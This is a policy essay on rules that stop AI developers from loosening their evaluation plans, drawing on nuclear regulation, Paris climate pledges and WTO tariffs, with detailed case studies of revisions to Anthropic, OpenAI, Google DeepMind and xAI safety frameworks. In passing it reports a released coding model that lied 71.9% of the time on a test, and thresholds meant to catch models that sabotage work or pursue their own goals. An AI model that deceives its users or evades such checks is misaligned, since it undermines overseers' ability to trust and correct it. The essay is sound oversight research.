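Susan Biniaz, formerly the State Department's lead climate lawyer, and the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argued that the agreement discourages weaker pledges but doesn't prohibit them. Article 4.3 gives them some support because it uses "will" where the treaty's clearest obligations use "shall". The legal scholars Lavanya Rajamani and Jutta Brunnée argued that the agreement's purpose weighs against lowering a pledge.

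In July 2025, the International Court of Justice read Article 4.3 fairly strictly, concluding in its advisory opinion on climate change that a country's successive pledges must become more demanding over time. The opinion isn't binding, and a country that lowers a pledge partway through its term could still argue that Article 4.11 applies instead.

Even if the law were clear, nobody could reject a weak pledge. The treaty requires its compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the committee's rules prevent it from considering what a pledge contains.

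The parties to an AI plan can avoid this dispute by stating explicitly that the developer may not loosen the plan without approval. If the plan said only that the developer may revise it "with a view to" stricter testing, the developer could raise its threshold from 20% to 30% and claim that nothing prohibited the change.

### How Brazil's pledge weakened while its percentage stayed the same

Brazil's first pledge, submitted in 2015, was to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 37% below their 2005 level by 2025, with an indicative cut of 43% by 2030. In its December 2020 update, Brazil confirmed both percentages and kept 2005 as the base year, but by then it had revised its estimate of its 2005 emissions. The table gives emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

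| | 2015 pledge | 2020 update | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated emissions in 2005 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Cut by 2030 | 43% | 43% | 53% |
| Emissions allowed in 2030 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The 2020 update allowed Brazil to emit about 400 million tonnes more in 2030 than the original 2015 pledge did, an increase of about a third. Environmental groups in Brazil objected, but no international body could make the government restore the old limit. In 2022 the government raised the cut to 50%, which still allowed slightly more emissions than the original pledge. Brazil returned to the original 1.2 billion tonnes only in 2023, after a change of president. Mexico's December 2020 update had a similar problem, because it kept the same percentage cut but applied it to a higher forecast.

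Revising the 2005 estimate was reasonable, since emissions from deforestation are hard to measure and countries ought to correct their figures as methods improve. But the revision also automatically raised the limit on future emissions. Brazil could have avoided this by keeping the original limit in tonnes and recalculating the percentage.

An AI plan has the same weakness if it defines danger relative to an older model. Suppose an alarm goes off when a new model scores at least 10 percentage points higher than last year's model, which scored 15%, so the threshold is 25%. The developer then retests last year's model with better elicitation, and it scores 24%. The threshold rises to 34%, so a new model that scores 30% no longer sets off the alarm, even though nobody has edited the plan.

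If the developer uses the better elicitation on both models, the new comparison may well be fairer. It should still go to review, because it can remove an alarm. The plan could also set a fixed threshold of 25% alongside the relative one and raise an alarm when either is reached.

### Did countries set their first pledges low?

Governments knew about the ratchet before they made their first pledges. At a conference in Lima in December 2014, they agreed that each country's coming pledge would go beyond what it had already undertaken. Most submitted their pledges before the Paris conference a year later. A government that expected to have to improve on its first pledge had a reason to start low.

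Some of the first pledges were easy to meet. Russia proposed to keep its emissions in 2030 at 70–75% of their 1990 level, counting the carbon its forests absorb. On that basis its emissions had already fallen to roughly half the 1990 level, so it could have met the target even if its emissions had risen substantially. India pledged that 40% of its electricity generating capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030 and reached that share in 2021. In 2022 it raised the target to 50%, which it reached in 2025.

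These cases don't prove that the ratchet caused governments to aim low. Even without a ratchet, a government might choose an easy target because it gives climate policy low priority or wants to avoid failing in public. India also benefited from a steep fall in the price of solar power, which was hard to predict in 2015.

Other countries promised more than they delivered. The United States pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, but in 2024 its emissions were only about 20% below that level. The ratchet's effect is hard to isolate because almost every country joined the agreement, which leaves hardly any similar countries outside it for comparison.

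The Paris record therefore shows that first commitments can be weak under a ratchet, but it gives little evidence of how much the ratchet contributes to that weakness.

### Where AI plans differ

The nuclear rule is the better model for an AI plan, but it relies on several things that an AI reviewer may not have.

| | Nuclear emergency plans | Paris pledges | AI evaluation plans |
|---|---|---|---|
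| Who can refuse a weaker version? | The NRC | Nobody | The reviewer, if the agreement or the law gives it that power |
| What does the commitment describe? | The ability to respond to an accident | Usually emissions | Test scores that stand in for danger |
| Does the rule require regular tightening? | No | Yes, every five years | No |

The NRC's greatest advantage is that it controls the licence. If it finds that an operator's emergency preparations no longer provide reasonable assurance, and the operator doesn't correct the problem within four months, the agency decides whether to shut the plant down or take other action. An AI reviewer that can only publish its disagreement is in much the same position as Brazil's critics in 2020. The evaluation plan needs to state that the developer can't release a model based on a test it loosened without approval.

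Nuclear operators can also more easily tell whether a change makes their plans worse. They can time a fire crew's journey or hold an exercise to see whether staff reach their posts. AI developers have too few known dangerous models to check a plan this directly, so more of their changes will have unclear effects and need review.

Finally, a reactor changes slowly, so an emergency plan that was adequate when the NRC approved it may stay adequate for years. An AI test can become outdated within months as attackers find better ways to use models, and a rule that only prevents loosening would let the developer keep using the outdated test. The Paris Agreement handles this better because it makes every government reconsider its pledge every five years. An AI plan could do the same on a shorter cycle, with a scheduled review at which the developer has to justify keeping each test as it is.

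## How AI developers and AI laws treat changes that loosen a plan

Leading AI developers can loosen their safety frameworks without an outsider's consent. Their own rules and the main AI laws mostly require them to publish the new version and sometimes to explain it. This is closer to the Paris Agreement than to the nuclear rule. A few promises allow only tightening, but the developer can usually amend those too.

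A safety framework covers more than an evaluation plan does, including security and release decisions. A change loosens the framework if it lets the developer do something the earlier version ruled out or skip something that version required.

### Who may change a safety framework

| Framework or law | Who approves a change? | What does the developer publish? | Is there a stricter rule for loosening? |
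|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The new version by its effective date, with a log of differences | No, but a few promises allow only improvement |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule it | The 2025 version came with a list of changes | Only for lowering safeguards because a competitor's are weaker |
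| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates | The 2025 version came with an announcement | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer, which then sends the update to the EU's AI Office | A log of what changed and why, for the AI Office | No, but the framework must stay "state-of-the-art" |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The new version and a justification, within 30 days of a material change | No |
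| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | The developer | Much the same as in California | No |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. The same procedure applies to adding a threshold and deleting one.

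Some of Anthropic's promises do specifically limit loosening. The company commits to keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse "equally or more robust" over time. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes to the safeguards described in its risk reports don't significantly increase risk. But the board could remove either promise through the ordinary procedure. A one-way rule therefore has to require the reviewer's approval for weakening the rule itself as well as the plan.

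The EU code comes closest to setting a minimum standard. Developers that sign it must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, a duty that METR builds into its template. They must also keep their frameworks state of the art, so a developer that dropped its hacking tests while its rivals kept theirs might breach the code. But it wouldn't need permission first, so the AI Office would have to object afterwards.

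California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can probably loosen its framework and then follow the looser version without breaking the law. For example, it could raise its threshold from 20% to 30%, release a model that scores 25%, and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change.

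A developer can also put its detailed promises in a document the law doesn't cover. Anthropic has a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework that the law requires. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks developers' safety policies, argues that the compliance framework contains much less and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. If Gallagher is right, California's duty to justify changes applies to the document that has fewer commitments to loosen.

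### Clauses triggered by competitors

Several developers have written in advance that they may lower their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version, in 2024, broadened the exception. It then applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This change loosened the policy even though Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same, because it allowed Anthropic to lower them later in more circumstances.

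OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms what the competitor has done
- judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's

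OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unprotected model raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models.

Stelling and colleagues warn that, under such clauses, when one company lowers its standards, the baseline drops for the rest. They also report an opposing argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI's conditions try to make loosening harder than tightening, but their main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An evaluation plan could list a competitor's behaviour as a reason for requesting a change and leave the decision to the reviewer.

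### Anthropic's longer testing interval and narrower security standard

Anthropic's 2023 policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. The company said the extra days had allowed better elicitation, and that the short interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over better methods.

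A longer interval between tests loosens the plan, but the reason for it could be sound. Suppose a rushed test catches a dangerous model 60% of the time and a thorough one 90%. Two rushed rounds in six months would catch 84% of such models if the results were independent (1 − 0.4²), slightly fewer than one thorough round, but they would catch most of them three months sooner. A reviewer might well have approved the longer interval in exchange for a commitment to more thorough tests.

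The new policy guaranteed the longer interval but not better tests. It replaced specific requirements, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation, with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers. It also dropped a required safety margin of six times the effective compute. Anthropic admitted that one set of its evaluations hadn't been designed to establish that margin. The company argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science couldn't yet support a precise margin.

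The same version stopped specifying tests in advance. Anthropic would instead argue, case by case, that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A one-way rule would have dealt with the second problem by letting Anthropic add better tests without approval, as long as it kept using the old ones. Without a written plan, a reviewer has nothing to compare later changes against.

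In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and Anthropic described it as minor because it amended a footnote. The company gave two main reasons:

- The biological threat it was guarding against involved large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and a universal jailbreak was a likelier cause of that than theft.
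- Relatively few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

Both points are plausible, but the change was still a loosening. A safeguard test based on the new standard could leave out attacks that a test based on the old standard had to include. Anthropic put the standard into effect for a new model later that month, so it had narrowed the requirement shortly before having to meet it. A reviewer would have wanted to know whether the company made the change because it had reassessed the threat or because it had found the original standard too hard to meet.

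### Changes that developers didn't explain

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests on versions of a model fine-tuned, or further trained, for the misuse being tested. The April 2025 version suggests fine-tuning when OpenAI will release the model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had left this change off its published list of changes.

The new text's rationale is that elicitation should match the access attackers will have. The text also calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, which recovers some of the ability that safety training hides. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model even if OpenAI never meant to release them. Dropping the tests of fine-tuned models can remove alarms, so the change is a loosening, and leaving it off the list made it harder to find.

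Stelling and colleagues describe other examples from 2025. In its February framework, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller copies of its publications. Google DeepMind merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that had none. It had also said that it would update its safety arguments, but changed this to say that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary".

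Replacing "will" with "may" clearly loosens a plan, because it lets the developer skip a step it previously had to take. It doesn't prove that the developer has skipped the step. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could strengthen its practice while simplifying its public text, but they object that outsiders can't tell whether it has done so or weakened its practice without a list of changes and the reasons for them.

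### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, is the most disputed revision so far. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment, among other changes.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Direction |
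|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or release | Delay only in limited cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead | Loosening |
| Automated AI research | First alarm when a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Alarm when a model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Loosening |
| Security against state-level theft | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry | Loosening |
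| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Loosening |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No category of its own | A separate category | Tightening |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months | Tightening |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it might be impossible for a company acting alone to meet the security requirements for later models. Anthropic said it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

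Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first reacted rather negatively to the revision, which dropped Anthropic's pause commitment. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. But they came to see the revision more favourably, partly because they prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old commitment also already had an exception, Anthropic kept its existing protections, and the new reports cover some models used only inside the company.

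Others were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. He also notes that Anthropic "can change the contents at any time", so the new policy depends on trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends such revisions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly by pointing to the incentives a binding policy creates, which the next section examines.

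A one-way rule would have let Anthropic introduce the risk reports immediately while the reviewer considered the changes to the pause commitment and the thresholds. The reports are valuable, but they can't replace a pause, because Anthropic can report that a risk is high and release the model anyway. The reviewer might still have approved some of the loosenings. If nobody can currently achieve a required level of security, a developer that keeps the requirement must either stop or break its commitment.

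The timing would also have mattered, because Anthropic removed a threshold when its models were close to it, which is when independent review is most useful. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wasn't simply avoiding scrutiny, though, since it had already promised reports on sabotage risk for its more capable new models and published one that day.

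### Smaller changes since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It describes each update in its log but doesn't label changes as stricter or weaker.

| Change | Direction |
|---|---|
| The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightening |
| Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted parts of a public report | Tightening |
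| At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosening |
| Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Loosening |
| New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| New threshold for automated AI research | Mixed |

The redefined weapons threshold is wider in one respect and narrower in another. Anthropic's roadmap, a separate list of safety goals, describes the earlier concern as models that significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.4 widens the threshold by including weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, but narrows it by requiring that the model substitute for a rare, world-leading specialist. A model that gave experts substantial help without replacing the specialist might have met the earlier threshold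 but wouldn't meet the new one.

The research threshold is now also met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. But Anthropic also decided that a steady overall rate of progress would not meet the threshold. If progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools restore it to its usual speed, they have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, yet the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that this balance could continue without any acceleration, and that the threshold is meant to detect acceleration. That may be the right reading, but it settles an open question in the way that makes the threshold less likely to be met.

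Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each risk report, whereas version 3.4 requires only "comprehensive internal feedback". The log entry for version 3.1 covers this change only vaguely, listing "how we use internal feedback" among changes described as mostly clarifications.

### A promise not to lower goals for the wrong reason

The roadmap introduced with version 3.0 contains the closest thing to a one-way rule in Anthropic's documents. Anthropic says it will try not to revise its goals "in a less ambitious direction because we simply can't execute". It may still lower a goal if it changes its mind about how best to reduce risk.

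This test depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely check. A company that is behind schedule can nearly always say it found a better use for its staff, and that may be true. In May 2026, ten days before a deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security by four and a half months. It said it had moved the resources to more general security improvements, which it expected to do more good. The delay could reflect a sensible change of priorities, a failure to execute, or both.

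Readers can check such changes in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old wording. One goal was to update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, within 90 days of an internal update. In July, Anthropic "clarified" that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If training and testing took four months, the public could wait about seven months instead of three. The NRC would treat this kind of change to a deadline's starting point as a potential reduction.

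In October, Anthropic retired the wider goal that included that deadline, 18 days after the goal's target date. The company had promised to attack its own safety arguments thoroughly, and it reported doing so "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic said it was reconsidering which alignment goals were most effective, and it kept the new 90-day promise.

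The same update reported that an automated system for finding jailbreaks had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, almost three months before the deadline. Anthropic also added goals on data-centre security and policy. Its log gives outsiders far more information than an unexplained new version would, but Anthropic still decides whether each lowered goal passes the company's own test.

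### Loosening a rule by reinterpreting it

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how much room for interpretation vague wording can leave. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

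Adler and Mowshowitz concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. One reading requires safeguards whenever a model is highly capable at hacking, and the other requires them only if the model can also work autonomously. Whichever reading is correct, the second is looser, because the extra condition can only reduce the number of cases that require safeguards. If OpenAI had added that condition by editing the framework, the paper check would have immediately identified a loosening.

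The second reading was also hard to apply, because OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. A developer may never have to introduce a safeguard that depends on a condition nobody can test. No independent body could settle the question before release.

Google faced a similar dispute that month. Its framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more. A numerical trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points on a named test, would have made it clearer whether the framework required new evaluations.

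Developers can still dispute whether a numeric limit applies. xAI's framework barred deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The numeric limit made the conflict easy to see, but xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

A plan could treat any interpretation that avoids an alarm as a proposed loosening. The stricter reading would apply until the reviewer decided, and the agreed meaning would then go into the plan. Under this rule, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed the disputed safeguards during the review. The rule could delay a release over a drafting error, but it would also give developers a good reason to draft carefully.

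### Who could stop a loosening?

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the group's best governance practices would have scored 75%.

The grades measure written commitments, so a company with good unpublished procedures could score badly. But published commitments are what matter for a change rule that outsiders are supposed to rely on. The grades also involve judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

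Some companies have internal checks. OpenAI's board committee can reverse management's decisions, and its advisory group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, although the leadership can act without the group. Anthropic was the only company with a clear oversight body outside its board, the Trust, but the board can change the policy without its approval.

Outside checks were weaker. None of the twelve companies scored above 25% for having third parties vet its evaluation methods, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, committed to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the board had properly approved removing a threshold, but would have no mandate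 to assess whether removing it was safe.

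## Whether the rule rewards weak first plans

A developer might promise less in its first plan if it knew that an outside reviewer could later refuse to let it loosen the plan. The one-way rule would then protect a plan that was weak from the start. Nuclear operators' surplus promises and the first Paris pledges raise the same worry, but neither case shows how large the effect is.

Economists have long studied a similar problem called the ratchet effect. Their findings apply only partly to evaluation plans, because a developer under a one-way rule mostly has a different reason to write a weak first plan.

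### When good results bring higher targets

The ratchet effect is the tendency to hold back performance because good results lead to higher targets. Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980) deals with planners who use current performance to set future targets.

Suppose a factory can produce 80 tonnes a year easily, or 100 tonnes with extra effort that costs its manager 12. The manager gains 1 for every tonne above the target and loses 1 for every tonne below it. If the target stays at 80, the extra effort brings in 20 and costs 12, so the manager makes the effort every year and is 24 better off after three years. Now suppose the target starts at 80 and then each year becomes the previous year's output. Three years of extra effort still cost 36, but they earn 20 only once, because the target rises to 100 after the first year. The manager does best to produce 80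 tonnes for two years and 100 in the last.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analysed a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is and doesn't commit in advance to a way of revising the firm's rewards. In their model, a productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to hide its ability by underproducing at first. The planner can make this more expensive for the firm by paying more for each extra unit in the first period than would be best if there were no second period.

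Under a one-way rule, the reviewer can refuse to let a developer loosen its plan but can't make the developer tighten it, so a developer that tests its models quickly and thoroughly doesn't automatically get a harder plan.

The ratchet effect could still return through scheduled reviews. Suppose a developer voluntarily runs ten attempts per task when its plan requires one. The reviewer learns that the developer can run ten and may ask for ten in the next approved plan. A developer that expects this might run only one.

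Lawmakers can create the same incentive. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's version 3.0 rewrite, observes that regulators can much more easily require practices that AI developers already follow than practices nobody has tried. He sees this as a reason for companies to do more, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation could take it as a reason to do less. A legal requirement would, however, impose the same costs on its rivals.

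*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments on the ratchet effect, in which workers restrict their output because they expect employers to respond to higher output by demanding more or paying less. The effect was substantial without competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated it. An AI developer will often face a single reviewer, which is closer to the case without competition. Letting developers choose among reviewers might reduce the ratchet effect, but they would have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one.

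The evidence from real companies is less clear. Earlier research found that companies raised managers' targets after good years but lowered them less, or not at all, after bad ones, according to an LSE blog post based on a survey of bonus plans at 666 organisations. Researchers commonly took this as a sign that the targets discouraged effort, but the post disputes that interpretation.

Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) also questioned it in *The Ratchet Effect*, using nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. They found that targets did rise after good performance, but managers who had done well tended to find their next targets easier to reach. This can happen if a company raises a target by 5% when the manager can now deliver 10% more. The researchers therefore rejected the ratchet effect in their data. The result was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible,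 which suggests that a reviewer could reduce the problem by promising not to make every voluntary test compulsory.

These findings all concern people working towards targets that someone else sets. They help predict how developers would respond to scheduled reviews, but they don't measure how much developers fear a commitment they can't drop.

### When a commitment is hard to drop

Suppose a developer is considering an optional test, such as a new simulation of an attack on a hospital network. The test has a 70% chance of being sound, in which case it is worth 10 to the developer because it reveals problems early and reassures customers. It has a 30% chance of being bad, perhaps because it raises alarms about harmless models. The developer loses 30 if it can't remove a bad test and nothing if it can remove it at once.

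| Can the developer remove a bad test? | Calculation | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, freely | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Yes, after a review that costs it 8 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 | 4.6 |
| No | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 | −2 |

The developer would adopt the test in the first two cases but not in the third. It holds back in the third case, even though nobody raises its targets in this example, because it doesn't yet know whether the test is any good and will have to accept the consequences if it isn't.

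The one-way rule matches the middle row, provided the reviewer always lets the developer remove a bad test. If the reviewer wrongly refused half of these requests, the expected value would fall from 4.6 to 0.1. A developer that expected this many refusals would therefore have almost no reason to volunteer the test.

The rule discourages uncertain tests most. If removal were impossible, the developer would need to be at least 75% confident that a test was sound before adopting it. If the developer could remove the test through a fair review that costs 8, it would need to be only about 44% confident. Tests for newly discovered hazards are likely to be the least certain, so a rule with no workable way to remove tests would tend to keep out the ones that add the most to a plan.

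#### The cost of an easy exit

The developer might also want to remove a good test. Suppose the 10 leaves out the cost of a justified alarm. A sound test has a 20% chance of catching a dangerous model, and the resulting delay would cost the developer 20.

If the developer can remove the test freely, it can do so as soon as it suspects that its next model will fail. The developer keeps the full expected value of 7, but the public loses the test when it matters. The developer could get around a ban on changes during testing by running the test privately.

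With an independent review, the developer has to accept the delay when a sound test catches a dangerous model, because the reviewer will refuse to remove the test. The chance of this is 14% (0.7 × 0.2), which lowers the expected value by 2.8, from 4.6 to 1.8. The value is still positive, so the developer has a reason to adopt the test, and the public is warned if it catches a dangerous model.

That holds only while the developer loses fairly little from the delay. If it lost 40, the expected value would be −1 and it wouldn't volunteer the test. A fair review that places little burden on the developer can therefore persuade it to try a test that might be bad, but someone else has to require tests whose justified alarms would harm the developer too much for it to volunteer them.

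#### Why developers may save their tests for later

The choice of baseline affects what goes into the first plan. Under the compromise suggested earlier, the developer can freely drop its own additions between releases, which also gives it a reason to keep new tests out of the first plan.

In the example without the cost of delay, putting the test in the first plan is worth 4.6 to the developer, because removing it later requires a review. Leaving it out and adding it voluntarily is worth up to 7. The developer would therefore run the test either way but prefer not to promise it. Outsiders would see a weak plan and a developer that did more than the plan required, though the developer might drop the extra tests once they became inconvenient.

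### What happened when Anthropic's promises became hard to change

Karnofsky gives the most direct evidence that how hard a policy is to loosen affects how ambitious its first version is. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He always expected the first version to change a great deal. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" initial design if he had known that people would treat weakening commitments as dishonourable.

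The obstacles to loosening Anthropic's policy were the company's reputation and its internal process, and Karnofsky says the revision took about a year of effort. A formal one-way rule could make loosening even harder, or it could make loosening easier, because a company accused of breaking a promise could point to an independent approval.

His account has limits because he is describing what he would have done in different circumstances and defending a loosening that he led. He also objects mainly to the pause commitment, which is far more burdensome than running another test.

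Version 3.0 provides evidence that depends less on hindsight. Anthropic wanted outsiders to review its risk reports and had already begun the process for its current one, but it committed to such reviews only for models above a very high capability threshold. Karnofsky explains that external review was high-stakes and experimental, and that setting the threshold high made the company less likely to regret the promise because it couldn't find a suitable reviewer. He adds that the threshold was probably too high, partly because the company hadn't had time to refine it.

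This closely matches the incentive in the example, because Anthropic was willing to try something but not yet willing to promise it. Karnofsky expected the later commitment to push the company to gain experience early, so its practice may be stronger than its promise, though the weak promise leaves it free to stop.

#### Pressure on the test results

A promise that is hard to change can also distort how a developer interprets its tests. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its older policy would have required safeguards that the company didn't expect to have in time. Karnofsky believed that the resulting pause or slowdown could badly damage the company with little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but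 he wanted to remove that pressure.

Under a one-way rule, a developer that can't loosen the consequences of an alarm may try to avoid triggering it. Exact thresholds and an independent check of the results would make this harder, but they wouldn't remove the motive. If a plan demands something nobody can achieve, the people who score the tests will still be under pressure.

Karnofsky's remedy is to set ambitious but achievable goals. He credits the older policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses, because many teams had to work towards a public goal they could reach. The goal of protecting models from state-backed thieves had no such effect, since the company saw no realistic way to meet it on the expected timetable. On this view, a more modest first plan can sometimes do more good than a stricter one. But the developer, which usually knows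 best what it can achieve, has a reason to understate what it can achieve.

#### The critics' reply

Critics point out that a promise means little if a company can withdraw it whenever keeping it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the threat of public anger enforced the old commitments. When Karnofsky cites that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments, he is objecting to the only penalty that existed. Mowshowitz accepts that published goals can still help, but he expects them to have little influence on a company that has decided to do something else.

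He also describes how a company can benefit from a strong promise before it has to keep it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the revision, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka believes this impression made it more socially acceptable to work there. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part.

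Easy loosening therefore creates the opposite temptation, which is to publish an impressive first plan, gain public trust and weaken the plan before it becomes expensive to follow. If a developer can later remove the hardest tests without penalty, it gains by including tests it never expects to run. A review requirement makes that strategy riskier, so some first plans would become less impressive because developers stopped making promises they didn't intend to keep.

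A one-way rule makes it hard to judge a first plan by its length. If developers promise less under the rule, the public loses any tests they would have run had they promised more, but gets a more accurate idea of what they will do.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Karnofsky writes that "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep a commitment purely because it made one, if that would mean a pause that doesn't make sense. Habryka even thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but wants the company held accountable for having published it. They disagree about whether a loosening should start with a presumption against it, as it would under a one-way rule.

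### What tariff promises show

Trade law offers a much larger set of commitments to examine. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise maximum tariffs, called bound rates, on many imported products. The rate a country actually charges is its applied rate. A government may charge less than its bound rate and later return to it without asking anyone, but it normally has to negotiate with its trading partners to go higher. This resembles a one-way rule with a fixed baseline.

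If governments feared commitments they couldn't drop, we would expect them to set their bound rates well above the tariffs they planned to charge. Many bound rates are much higher. Kuenzel (2024) compared the rates product by product and found that in 33 WTO members, most products had a bound rate at least 25 percentage points above the applied rate. For example, a country might charge 10% but have promised only not to exceed 35%. In another 59 members, the gaps varied more. Only a handful, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, had no gap for most or all of their products.

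Some products have no bound tariff rate. The WTO's *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025) explains that commitments cover all agricultural products in principle, but that some members have bound far fewer of their other tariffs. Comparing a country's average bound and applied rates is therefore valid only if the country has bound all its tariffs.

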